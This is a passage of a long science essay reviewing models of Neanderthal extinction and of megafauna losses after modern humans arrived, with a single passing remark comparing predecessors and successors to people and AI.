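We can't infer how common absorption was from the Neanderthal DNA in living people, because very little interbreeding could account for it. In the model of *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans* (2011), the two populations most likely exchanged one pair of individuals about every 77 generations. The DNA of late Neanderthals is better evidence, because if Neanderthals had merged gradually into the modern human population, the last of them should have had many recent modern human ancestors. In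 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues looked for such ancestry in five late Neanderthals from Europe and western Asia and found none.

A rough calculation also suggests that few Neanderthals were absorbed. If the founding population of non-Africans had 5,000 breeding members, 2 per cent of its ancestry would correspond to about 100 Neanderthals. Estimates of the whole Neanderthal population range from 5,000 to 70,000. The figure of 100 understates how many joined modern human groups, because some of those groups died out and natural selection later removed many Neanderthal genes. Even so, absorption probably explains the disappearance of only a minority of Neanderthals.

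### Overlapping habitats

Competition is a plausible explanation only if Neanderthals and modern humans depended on the same resources. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, compared the places where each population could live. They used stone tools to assign well-dated archaeological sites to one population or the other, and simulated the climate of three periods between 43,300 and 36,500 years ago. With software that ecologists use to predict animal ranges, they then identified the conditions each population's sites shared and mapped where else those conditions occurred.

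Until about 38,600 years ago, the predicted ranges of Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped broadly. In the mild period that followed, Neanderthal sites occurred only near the Mediterranean, although the conditions they had previously lived in now covered a much larger area. Modern humans were expanding at the same time, and Banks and colleagues concluded that competition with them, rather than climate, had confined the Neanderthals.

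That conclusion relies on only five Neanderthal sites from the mild period. The model correctly predicted three or four of the five, depending on how strict the test was, and none of these results was statistically significant. If Higham's dates are right, the Neanderthals may have disappeared before the mild period began. Living in similar climates is only indirect evidence that the two populations competed for food or space.

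### A cultural head start

If the two populations did need the same things, a modest advantage could have decided which one survived. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, asked whether culture alone could provide that advantage. They extended the Lotka–Volterra equations so that larger populations produced more inventions, and inventions let the land support more people. A population could then settle into one of two stable states, small with a simple culture or large with an advanced one. In the model, a small group of modern humans with a more advanced culture could drive out a larger local population of equally intelligent Neanderthals. This was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed.

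Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, added geography. They gave the two populations identical abilities but started modern humans at a high density, M_H, and Neanderthals at a low one, M_L. A single number, b, is the niche overlap. By the test of rarity, Neanderthals can recover where modern humans are at their full density only if

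b × M_H < M_L

In the main example, M_H is 50 and M_L is 20, which gives modern humans a fitness advantage of 2.5 (50/20) and puts the threshold at b = 0.4. When b is 0.5, modern humans replace the Neanderthals completely. When b is 0.1, both survive, with modern humans at a density of about 48 and Neanderthals at about 15, and Wakano and colleagues expect that interbreeding would absorb the Neanderthals.

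In both versions, a sparse first wave of modern humans lives among the Neanderthals for some time before a denser wave arrives. The first wave spreads by using resources the Neanderthals leave unused, and the second spreads because a more skilled population can live at higher density. The two groups could therefore have coexisted peacefully before the Neanderthals were replaced, and the Neanderthals would have had little warning.

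The explanation's weak point is the head start it gives modern humans. Wakano and colleagues concede that placing all modern humans at the high level and all Neanderthals at the low one may be special pleading, but they show that a partial head start can be enough. If the high level requires too many skilled people, the second wave retreats and both populations persist at the same low density. The absorption version also predicts that Neanderthals would have spread into Africa and left ancestry there. Geneticists have found only small amounts of Neanderthal DNA in Africans, and later migrants from Eurasia probably brought most of it.

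Any advantage modern humans had over Neanderthals need not have been innate. Stanford News' *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) notes that the two populations had brains of essentially the same size. Cultural development and population growth can reinforce each other, so an initial difference that arose by chance could have kept growing.

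### Replacement without any advantage

Kolodny and Feldman (2017) showed in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* that modern humans could have replaced the Neanderthals without being better at anything. Their model gives Europe a fixed number of bands. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another randomly chosen band takes its place. Occasionally a band from Africa is among the candidates.

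If bands migrate only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear eventually. Their numbers rise and fall by chance and cannot recover from zero, whereas modern humans can always arrive again. If bands migrate both ways, the population with the larger homeland still usually wins. Its odds are roughly the square of the ratio of the two population sizes, so a homeland with twice as many bands gives odds of nearly four to one.

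Kolodny and Feldman tested whether modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals by chance alone within an assumed overlap of 12,000 years. For 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the chance model only if a territory changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They also argue that selection is weak in small populations, so modern humans would probably have replaced the Neanderthals even if the Neanderthals had been slightly better adapted.

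Shultz and colleagues argue that chance alone does not explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals. They simulated a line of 100 bands, half Neanderthal and half modern human, with a border that moved whenever one side took a vacant place from the other. Replacement took about 250,000 steps when each side had an even chance of taking the place, and about 50,000 when modern humans had a 55 per cent chance. For replacement to finish within 10,000 years, bands could have lasted only 4 years on average with even chances, compared with 20 years when modern humans had the advantage. If bands lasted 20 years, replacement by chance would have needed at least 50,000 years of contact.

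The shorter overlap in recent chronologies is a bigger problem for the chance explanation if there were many bands. In Kolodny and Feldman's simulations with a map, each territory changed hands a median of 28 times when there were 100 bands and 694 times when there were 500. If the overlap lasted 12,000 years, that is about once every 430 years with 100 bands and once every 17 years with 500. If it lasted 5,000 years, the intervals shrink to about 180 years and 7 years. Chance could still have eliminated a very small Neanderthal population, but the shorter overlap makes it a poor explanation for the loss of a large one.

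Shultz and colleagues also regard the assumption of one-way migration as a hidden advantage for modern humans, since something must explain why they could settle among Neanderthals but Neanderthals could not settle in Africa. If the two groups had been evenly matched, Neanderthals should have entered Africa many times, but archaeologists have found none of their bones or tools there. The assumption that modern humans had a larger homeland is less suspect. Africa may have supported more people, in which case the Neanderthals lost partly because of where they lived.

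### A population already in danger

Neanderthals might have died out even if modern humans had never arrived. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations without modern humans, following each for up to 10,000 years. They used birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers and matching death rates so that the results would not depend on Neanderthals being inferior.

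Inbreeding alone was rarely fatal. At the levels of genetic harm that researchers have estimated in living people, it endangered only populations of about 50. *Allee effects* were much more dangerous. These occur when individuals in a sparse population breed less, for example because mates and helpers are hard to find. In the model, the share of women who give birth each year is

E = p₀ × N / (N + A)

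where N is the population size, A is the strength of the effect, and p₀ is the share who would give birth if low numbers caused no difficulty. Vaesen and colleagues set p₀ at about one in three, which means a birth every three years. In a population of 1,000, an A of 301 lengthened the interval to about four years, and all ten simulated populations died out. Intervals among recent hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so an interval of four years would not be unusual.

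Such a small change is fatal because the simulated populations grow by less than 1 per cent a year even under good conditions. Nobody has measured A in Neanderthals, so the model shows only that Allee effects could have eliminated them.

The timing is also hard to explain, because Neanderthals had lived in small, scattered groups for hundreds of thousands of years. Vaesen and colleagues reply that any small population will eventually have a long enough run of bad luck, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if that happened across Europe just after modern humans arrived. They also suggest, more convincingly, that modern humans may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from one another. This would have made every group more vulnerable even if the two populations never competed for food.

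DNA evidence published in 2026 weakens the case for inbreeding as a cause of the extinction. *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day, 2026) reports on 27 Neanderthals who lived in the Meuse Basin of Belgium and France between 49,000 and 40,000 years ago. Geneticists found almost no mating between close relatives, even first cousins. *Ancient DNA Reveals a Genetic Surprise in The Last Neanderthals* (Cockerill, 2026) also reports that genetic deterioration may not have been the major cause of the extinction.

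*Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* attributes bone anomalies in another group, a family from El Sidrón, to inbreeding. According to Kuta (2026), in *What Killed the Neanderthals?*, most Neanderthals who lived between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago came from a single lineage and had very similar DNA, after the population had shrunk in a colder climate. This similarity does not contradict the Meuse findings, because people can avoid having children with their cousins and still have little genetic variety if they all descend from a few distant ancestors.

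### Climate and food

Climate change may have reduced the number of Neanderthals, but they had survived many earlier cold periods. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues, 2025) models the land where Neanderthals could have lived before modern humans settled in Europe. The area of suitable land held steady or grew while the population fell, so a lack of suitable land does not explain the decline.

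In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate physicist Axel Timmermann compared the effects of climate and competition by simulating Neanderthals and modern humans as they spread, competed and interbred in a changing landscape. In the simulation, abrupt climate shifts mattered in some regions, particularly northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction as a whole. The simulation produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

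This is weaker evidence of an advantage than it may seem, because Timmermann chose how much better modern humans were, and Kolodny and Feldman's model also produces an outcome like the real one without any difference in ability. Timmermann's simulations show that his model needs this advantage. That is a narrower claim than the one he makes in a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, where he says they "show clearly" that modern humans caused the extinction.

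More recent simulations suggest that the number of newcomers mattered. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction*, an article from November 2026, describes a model of Europe between 55,000 and 27,000 years ago. Neanderthals died out in at least 82 per cent of the runs, but climate rarely drove them to extinction unless the incoming population grew large.

The supply of prey may have affected how long Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* reports a longer overlap in regions that could support more small and medium-sized plant-eaters. Where the land was less productive or less reliable, Neanderthals disappeared before modern humans arrived or soon afterwards. We would expect this pattern if competition for food contributed to their disappearance, though poor land would also have made Neanderthals more vulnerable to bad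 luck.

The table sets out how far each kind of model depends on an advantage that its makers assumed.

| Model | What favours modern humans | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition with culture | A head start in skills and population density | Both populations can persist at equal density |
| Migration and chance | One-way migration or a larger homeland | Either population may win |
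| Genetic dilution | An unlimited supply of migrants | The two ancestries mix, and neither need disappear |
| Competition in a changing climate | Better use of scarce food | The extinction is not realistic |
| Small population alone | Nothing, because the model leaves them out | Neanderthals may still die out |

In several of these models, modern humans have an advantage because they are more numerous or have a larger source of migrants. None of these models depends on modern humans having been more intelligent.

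### Competition within the genus *Homo*

Neanderthals were one of several human species that vanished late in prehistory. Van Holstein and Foley found that when there were more species of *Homo*, new ones appeared more often and existing ones died out less often. In many animal groups, by contrast, new species appear more slowly when there are already many related species, and theory predicts that existing ones will die out faster.

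The result for extinction looks much stronger than the result for new species. In the two analyses that corrected for missing fossils, greater diversity went with less extinction in more than 99 per cent of the estimates. It went with more new species in only 78 per cent of the estimates in one analysis and 84 per cent in the other.

Van Holstein and Foley found that extinction appears to be fastest when diversity is low. They suggest that a species with new ways of living may sometimes have replaced several others at about the same time, which would produce this pattern because each extinction leaves fewer species. They propose that *H. sapiens* replaced the last of the other humans in this way. Alternatively, the climate may have killed most of them, while *H. sapiens*, an extreme generalist, left the survivors no room to branch into new species.

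The data fit both ideas but cannot confirm either. Van Holstein and Foley did not compare the effects of climate and competition, and they acknowledge that the extinctions may have clustered for reasons unrelated to diversity. Their dataset also contains only seven species of *Homo*, six of which died out.

The corrected dates are also a problem, because they place the end of the Neanderthals about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years later than the archaeological evidence does. They also have *Homo erectus* surviving into about the last 10,000 years, although its youngest known fossils, from Java, are more than 100,000 years old. The correction therefore moves several extinctions closer to the present and to each other, which could strengthen the apparent link between greater diversity and less extinction. With the published fossil dates, only 77 per cent of the estimates showed that link,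 and the plausible range included no link at all.

### Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis*

The Denisovans, a sister group of the Neanderthals, lived across much of Asia. Geneticists identified them from DNA in 2010, and researchers still have only a few of their fossils, including a large skull from Harbin in China that was recognised as Denisovan in 2025. Modern humans interbred with them more than once, and some people in New Guinea and the Philippines have several per cent Denisovan ancestry. Like the Neanderthals, the Denisovans no longer exist as a separate population. Nobody knows when the last of them died, so it is much harder to judge whether modern humans displaced them.

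Shultz and colleagues count the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and archaic humans in Africa as three contests, all of which modern humans won. If each contest had been a coin toss, modern humans would have had a one in eight chance of winning all three. Their three wins are therefore weak evidence against pure chance, especially since a larger population could have favoured modern humans each time.

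*Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and left no known DNA in living people. Van Holstein and Foley list it as surviving until about 20,000 years ago. But in 2016 the excavators revised the dates of the main site, and the youngest known bones are now dated to about 60,000 years ago and the youngest tools to about 50,000. The earliest good evidence of modern humans at the site is from about 46,000 years ago, so the two species may never have met. Small-bodied humans had lived on Flores for some 700,000 years. The sea had kept most competitors away, but that protection could last only until a newcomer learned to build boats.

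### Which conditions mattered

The Neanderthals' fate is good evidence that a predecessor can disappear without being far less capable than its successor. Researchers disagree about whether modern humans were more intelligent than Neanderthals, and a very small advantage of any kind could have been enough. In Shultz and colleagues' simulations, a side with a 52 per cent chance of taking each contested territory was almost certain to win eventually.

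The evidence best fits an explanation in which Neanderthals and modern humans had similar needs, the Neanderthal population was small and scattered, and the newcomers came from a larger population elsewhere. Earlier encounters are evidence that numbers mattered, because the Neanderthals apparently outlasted modern humans when only a few had arrived. A predecessor's survival in early encounters may therefore not reliably predict what happens once its successor becomes common.

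We cannot tell from the evidence whether the Neanderthals would have survived if modern humans had stayed in Africa, or how many died through violence or disease. We can also infer little from it about a successor that has a much larger advantage or cannot interbreed with its predecessor. Interbreeding preserved some Neanderthal DNA, but people and AI cannot interbreed.

Modern humans may also have harmed Neanderthals indirectly, by hunting the large animals on which both depended.

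## Human arrival and the extinction of large animals

Fifty thousand years ago, every continent except Antarctica had plant-eating animals as big as a rhinoceros. Mammoths lived across Europe, northern Asia and North America, giant ground sloths lived in both Americas, and Australia had *Diprotodon*, a relative of the wombat that weighed more than two tonnes. Biologists call large animals *megafauna*, usually meaning those above about 44 kilograms. Most of the largest have since died out, in most regions after modern humans arrived.

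Mammoths ate grass and other plants that people cannot digest, so the two had very little niche overlap and did not compete for food as modern humans and Neanderthals may have done. Given so little overlap, Chesson's condition implies that competition alone could not have removed the mammoths, but people could also prey on them.

### Losses by continent

The largest animals were the most likely to die out. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal with an average weight of a tonne or more survived. The survivors are three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two species of wild cattle. Very few continental mammals under 10 kilograms died out, and plants and sea animals lost few species. Earlier extinctions in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out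 were not concentrated among large animals in this way.

*Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) lists 177 mammal species of 10 kilograms or more that died out, or vanished from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table shows the paper's counts with approximate dates.

| Region | Species lost | Main period of loss (years ago) | Arrival of modern humans (years ago) |
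|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Spread over a long time | Evolved there |
| Asia | 38 | 60,000–5,000, varying by region | By about 50,000, long after earlier humans |
| Europe | 19 | 60,000–5,000, varying by region | 54,000–45,000, long after earlier humans |
| Australia and New Guinea | 26 | 60,000–40,000 | 65,000–50,000 |
| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 | At least 15,000 |
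| South America | 62 | From 20,000–15,000 until as late as 7,000–5,000 | About 15,000 |

The regional counts add up to more than 177 because some species disappeared from more than one continent. Uruguay lost the largest share of its large mammal species, 78 per cent, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13 per cent.

Counts of genera show a similar pattern. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon* puts the worldwide loss at about 101 of 150 megafaunal genera. *Large-scale mitogenomic analysis of the phylogeography of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* gives losses of around 36 per cent of large mammal genera in Eurasia and 72 per cent in North America.

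The species that survived became much rarer. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, estimated past population sizes from the genomes of 139 living species. An animal inherits two copies of most of its DNA, and the differences between the copies can be used to estimate how many breeding animals there were in its ancestors' populations. Populations had declined in 91 per cent of the species, and the largest species had declined most. Overall, populations fell by about 3 per cent between one million and 50,000 years ago, and have fallen by about 89 per cent since then. If competition from the extinct animals had been keeping the survivors' numbers down, those numbers should have increased.

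### How a small yearly take can end a species

Hunter-gatherers lived at low densities, so it may seem unlikely that they could have killed off whole species. But they only had to kill slightly more animals each year than the herds could replace. A population of N animals, in surroundings that can support K of them, grows by rN(1 − N/K) a year, where r is its intrinsic growth rate. If hunters kill a fixed fraction h of the animals each year, then

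dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

Setting this to zero gives the size at which the population holds steady:

N = K(1 − h/r)

The result is above zero only if h is smaller than r. If hunters take 6 per cent of every species each year, h is 0.06. At that rate, a fast breeder with an r of 0.35 settles at about 83 per cent of its former number, but a slow breeder with an r of 0.05 dies out.

The slow breeder's decline would be quick by the standards of the fossil record. Starting from 10,000 animals, the population would halve in about 15 years, fall to 1,000 in about 90 years and be down to one animal after roughly 740 years. With 1,000 left, hunters across the whole range would be killing only 60 a year, and the population would be shrinking by about 1.5 per cent a year, which nobody would easily notice within a lifetime. The hunters could therefore wipe out the species without intending to.

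These growth rates are realistic, though an r of 0.05 is a little low for elephants in good conditions. A female elephant is pregnant for 22 months and usually has one calf about every four years. The protected herd at Addo in South Africa grew by nearly 6 per cent a year in the late twentieth century, and about 7 per cent is close to the maximum for elephants. At an r of 0.07, a 6 per cent take would leave the population at 14 per cent of its former size, and an 8 per cent take would drive it extinct. White-tailed deer are far more resilient. Six released in a fenced reserve in Michigan in 1928 grew to about 160 in six years, which implies an r of about 0.55.

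In 1983, Graeme Caughley and Charles Krebs estimated that r, the maximum yearly growth rate of a population, is about 1.5 × W^(−0.36) for plant-eating mammals, where W is the adult weight in kilograms. This gives 0.34 for a 60-kilogram animal and 0.08 for one weighing three tonnes. Because larger species replace their losses more slowly, indiscriminate hunting still removes them first.

People breed even more slowly than elephants. The Hutterites, a North American farming community with very large families, grew by about 4 per cent a year between 1880 and 1950, near the fastest sustained growth from births alone that demographers have recorded. In the equation, h can stand for any added cause of death, so a human population that kept losing an extra 5 per cent a year would also die out.

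### Hunters who can live on other food

The model assumes that hunters keep killing the same fraction of a species as it becomes rare. Gause's *Didinium* starved once its only prey was gone, but human hunters could turn to deer, fish, shellfish and plants. In the example above, they could kill about 5 per cent of the fast breeder's original number every year, indefinitely. The hunters would therefore not decline along with the slow breeder, and could go on killing any of its remaining members they came across.

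The assumption could be wrong in either direction. If a rare species retreats to places that hunters seldom visit, h falls and some animals may survive. If hunters seek it out for its meat, its ivory or the prestige of killing it, h rises.

Critics of the hunting explanation often point out that early hunter-gatherers had broad diets. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) describes bones of small game and aquatic animals, as well as large animals, from many sites. These bones are good evidence that people did not live only on mammoths, but broad diets would have made it easier for hunting to cause extinctions, because hunters could survive on other food when large animals became scarce.

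People in some places also ate a great deal of large game. In 2024 James Chatters and colleagues analysed the bones of a small child who died in Montana about 12,800 years ago and had fed largely on his mother's milk. They estimated that mammoth made up roughly 40 per cent of the mother's diet, more than any other animal. Luciano Prates and colleagues reported in 2025 that animals now extinct were the main prey of people in southern South America until about 11,600 years ago.

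In 2001 the palaeontologist John Alroy published a more detailed version of the harvest argument, a simulation of people spreading through North America among 41 species of large plant-eater. The simulated hunters killed prey at random, grew slowly in number and could also live on other food. The simulation correctly predicted whether 32 of the 41 species survived, and most of its extinctions were complete about 1,200 years after people arrived. However, guessing that all 41 species died out would also have scored well, because most of them did. The simulation is better evidence that a small population of hunters could have caused the extinctions than that it did.

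### The moa of New Zealand

New Zealand had nine species of moa, flightless birds, the largest of which weighed more than 200 kilograms. Polynesian settlers arrived around the late thirteenth century, and all nine species were extinct within about 150 to 200 years. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the country had fewer than 2,500 people when the last moa died, or about one for every 100 square kilometres.

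Moa were unusually vulnerable because they took several years to mature and laid few eggs, and people ate both the birds and the eggs. Climate is a poor explanation because there was no change comparable to the end of an ice age. Morten Allentoft and colleagues also found no sign in moa DNA that the birds were declining before people arrived. Settlers' fires destroyed much of the forest in the drier east, but moa also disappeared from areas that kept their forest.

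As moa became scarce, the settlers could eat fish, shellfish, seals and garden crops instead. Haast's eagle, a giant bird of prey that had lived mainly on moa, had no such alternative and died out too.

### Why Africa and southern Asia lost fewer

African animals had lived alongside humans and their relatives for millions of years, and southern Asian animals for more than a million. The usual explanation for their survival is that they evolved to cope with human hunters as the hunters gradually improved. In the harvest model, becoming warier would lower h, and breeding at a younger age would raise r. Australian and American animals had no contact with humans of any kind before modern humans arrived.

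As this idea predicts, Sandom and colleagues found that extinctions were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, intermediate in the parts of Eurasia where earlier humans had lived, and highest where *Homo sapiens* was the first human to arrive. But the same pattern would appear if the most vulnerable African and Asian species had died out before the count began, 132,000 years ago. Sub-Saharan Africa lost its last sabre-toothed cats and many of its largest plant-eaters long before then. Svenning and colleagues note that the largest tortoises, which are easy to catch, vanished first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, much later from Australia and the Americas, and last from islands.

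Earlier losses of vulnerable species cannot be the whole explanation. African and Asian elephants breed about as slowly as mammoths probably did, so under the harvest model hunters should have wiped them out first. Something must have kept h low. The causes may have included the elephants' wariness of people, forests and swamps that hunters rarely entered, and diseases that had evolved alongside people and kept human numbers down.

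Europe also fits poorly with the idea that a shared history with humans protected large animals. Capable hunters, including Neanderthals, had lived there for hundreds of thousands of years, yet Europe still lost 19 large species. Sandom and colleagues suggest that earlier humans were absent from much of northern Eurasia in cold periods, so animals there had a refuge until modern humans arrived. Genomic evidence gives some support to the idea that humans had long put pressure on large animals. Bergman and colleagues found that large animals in Africa and Eurasia were already declining slightly before modern humans spread, while those in Australasia and the Americas were not. Increasingly severe ice ages might explain some of this.

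Temperatures changed relatively little after the last ice age in both Africa and much of South America, yet South America lost more large species than any other continent. A stable climate therefore does not explain why Africa lost fewer.

Whatever protected the African and Asian animals earlier, they declined as people became better equipped. Elephants and rhinoceroses have disappeared from most of China in the past few thousand years. Estimates based on the ivory trade suggest that Africa had about 27 million elephants before the heaviest hunting of the nineteenth century. It has roughly 400,000 today.

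### Humans or climate

Scientists have argued about the cause of these extinctions for more than 200 years. The 2025 review of the debate covered 360 papers. Researchers mainly blamed humans in 23 per cent of them, climate in another 23 per cent, and both in 20 per cent. Most of the others gave no main cause. Researchers writing in ecology journals blamed humans more often than climate (36 per cent of papers against 17), while those writing in Quaternary science, the study of the recent ice ages, blamed climate more often (31 per cent against 15).

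Conclusions also vary with the scale of the study. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to humans, as do nearly all studies of islands, but most studies of Eurasia and the Arctic attribute them to climate. These findings can be compatible, since a cold spell may have killed off one species in Siberia without explaining why large animals died out in Florida, Uruguay and Australia.

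Sandom and colleagues divided the continents into 229 countries and smaller regions. They compared the share of large mammals each had lost with its human history and with how much its climate had changed since the coldest part of the last ice age. Human history explained 64 per cent of the variation, and the best climate model explained 20 per cent. Climate made a clear difference only in Eurasia. If hunting had mainly killed off animals already stressed by climate, climate's effect should have been strongest in the Americas and Australia, where it was absent.

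The three categories of human history largely follow continental boundaries, which weakens this comparison. Australia and the Americas differ from Africa in other ways, and the method would attribute the effects of some of those differences to people. *Megafauna extinctions in the late-Quaternary are linked to human range expansion* (2023) used a wider set of models, covering both how many species died out and how strongly the extinctions were skewed towards large species. Models that included human factors did better than every model based only on climate.

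Bergman and colleagues avoided some of the problems with comparing places by following each species through time. They fitted the relationship between climate and population size using data from 742,000 to 100,000 years ago, then used it to predict later population sizes. The predictions were good until about 75,000 years ago, after which real populations fell increasingly far below them. Of 32 models for the whole period, the best used only the arrival of people as a predictor. The method averages over long stretches of time, so it cannot detect the effect of a sudden cold spell lasting a thousand years. In the Americas, the decline also seems to have begun before the earliest accepted evidence of people.

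The best argument against climate as the cause of the extinctions is that the animals had already survived similar changes. Svenning and colleagues point out that ice ages of about the same severity had recurred for a million years. Elephants and their relatives lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and have been absent for only the last 10,000. Many of the extinct species could live in varied climates and on varied plants. Horses died out in North America but have thrived there since people reintroduced them, so the continent had not become unsuitable for them.

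Lake mud provides another test because it preserves spores of fungi that grow on the dung of large plant-eaters. In eastern North America, the spores declined roughly 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the Younger Dryas, a sharp cold period that researchers had often blamed for the extinctions. In northern Australia, they declined about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was fairly steady.

Svenning worked on all four of these studies, so they do not independently confirm one another. But they use different kinds of evidence, and together they strongly support the conclusion that people were the main cause of the extinctions worldwide. They are less informative about what happened to a particular species in a particular region.

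### North America

North America lost at least 37 genera of megafauna, about 80 per cent of the total, according to Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. They list reasons to doubt that hunters were responsible. Archaeologists have found few kill sites, bison and some other animals lost genetic diversity before people arrived, and a species of spruce also died out, although people did not hunt it.

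Researchers have tried to track the decline by counting radiocarbon dates, assuming that more dated bones or campfires from a period mean that more animals or people were alive then. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, found that the cause varied by species and region. Three declines seemed to result from hunting, five from climate change, and one from both.

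Stewart and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a method that separates real changes in numbers from uncertainty in the dates. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, the number of animals had no detectable relationship with the number of people, but it fell when temperatures fell, as measured by oxygen in Greenland ice. Both results held for all the animals together and for individual groups.

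Spencer Pelton and colleagues objected in 2022 that the records were too poor for this purpose. Some of the dates taken as evidence of people might have nothing to do with them. Older bones are also more likely to have decayed, so fossils become scarcer further back in time. Temperatures also fall going back towards the coldest part of the ice age, so fossil numbers and temperature could appear to be linked when they are not. In *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist* (2022), Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt removed the disputed dates, repeated the analysis for a period that included both warming and cooling, and got the same result. They accept that larger datasets could change it.

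A more basic problem is that hunting can reduce a herd without producing the correlation they tested for. In the harvest model, the number of hunters determines how fast a herd shrinks, not how large it is at the time. A constant number of hunters could reduce a herd for 700 years, and the two series would show no correlation. The analysis is good evidence against the idea that humans wiped out the animals as their own population grew rapidly, but it is much weaker evidence against steady hunting by a small population. Cold may also have made the herds smaller in the meantime, leaving fewer animals for hunters to kill.

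### Australia

The Australian record is harder to interpret because the extinctions happened near the limit of radiocarbon dating and archaeologists have found no kill sites. In *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) analysed 659 fossil ages and found no link between the extinctions and drought or climate variability. They estimated that the animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived.

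van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, found a much shorter overlap. They measured dung-fungus spores in a core from the sea floor off south-western Australia. Spores were abundant from 150,000 to 45,000 years ago and then dropped sharply within about 2,000 years. By their dating, this was within 4,000 years of people spreading across the continent.

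Hunting could easily have caused a decline over 4,000 years if people killed animals slightly faster than the populations could replace them. An overlap of 13,500 years, by contrast, would mean that people hunted very lightly at first, took a long time to reach some of the animals, or did most of the damage by means other than hunting.

*Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration* argues that environmental change caused the extinctions. (Sahul was the landmass that joined Australia, New Guinea and Tasmania when sea levels were lower.) If people had killed the animals soon after arriving, the losses should have begun in the north, where people probably landed, and then followed the coasts. But at a rich fossil site in the north-east, large animals survived long after people had reached the continent and disappeared as conditions worsened. One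 site cannot establish the cause for a whole continent, but it makes a very rapid extinction everywhere unlikely.

### Early and late arrivals on islands

Unlike the people who settled New Zealand, much earlier island settlers were often not disastrous for the animals there. Julien Louys and colleagues examined more than 30 islands that people or their extinct relatives had reached between 2.6 million and 11,700 years ago. According to the American Museum of Natural History, the team found very few cases in which extinctions soon followed the first arrival. Even in those cases, they could not separate the effect of people from that of environmental change.

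*Dwarfism and gigantism drive human-mediated extinctions on islands*, by Rozzi, Lomolino and colleagues, seems to reach a different conclusion. The study combined data on 1,231 living and 350 extinct species of island mammal. Where mammals overlapped with *Homo sapiens*, extinction rates were about 17 times as high as before humans arrived. Where they overlapped with earlier humans, rates were about twice as high, but the plausible range ran from a small decrease to almost a fivefold increase. Species that had evolved into extreme dwarfs or giants were the most likely to die out, probably because they had lived longest without predators and had lost their defences.

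Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different periods. Louys and colleagues looked only at arrivals before 11,700 years ago, while Rozzi and colleagues also included the later voyages of farmers and seafarers. Some of the sharpest increases that Rozzi and colleagues found came about 16,000 and 2,000 years ago. *Scientists’ warning* likewise describes the effect of early island settlers as moderate, and attributes the later damage to farming, better boats and larger populations.

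Louys and colleagues' result also partly reflects missing evidence. *Direct dating of Pleistocene stegodon from Timor Island, East Nusa Tenggara* reports that researchers do not know when Timor's extinct relatives of the elephant died out or when modern humans arrived, so nobody can say whether the two events were close together. Some early losses do hint at a role for humans or their relatives. *The Biophysical Effects of Neolithic Island Colonization* notes that a dwarf relative of the elephant vanished from Flores about 900,000 years ago, not long after the first human relatives reached the area. Hunter-gatherers may also have contributed to the loss of nearly 90% of the mammals unique to Mediterranean islands at the end of the last ice age.

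Still, the contrast between early and late arrivals is large enough to suggest that the newcomers' tools, numbers and ways of getting food mattered at least as much as their presence did. An island species could live beside people for thousands of years and then die out when the people grew more numerous or adopted new tools or ways of getting food.

*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts 351 mammal extinctions since about 129,000 years ago. That many extinctions would have taken about 1.75 million years at the rate when that period began, but would take only about 810 years at today's rate.

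### Fire and the loss of habitat

People can eliminate animals without hunting them, by burning or clearing the places where they live. In the harvest equation, this lowers K instead of adding to h. If a fire regime halves the land's capacity, the population settles at half its former size and persists, unless it becomes so small that chance events could wipe it out. Hunting above the replacement rate eliminates the population however much land it has. Habitat loss and hunting together are worse than either alone, because a smaller herd takes less time to hunt out.

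F. Robin O'Keefe and colleagues found in 2023 that most of the large mammals at the La Brea tar pits in Los Angeles had disappeared by about 12,900 years ago, during a period of warming and drying when fires increased sharply. They concluded that growing human numbers had helped cause the fires. Hunting may have contributed to the fires by removing plant-eaters that kept down the brush.

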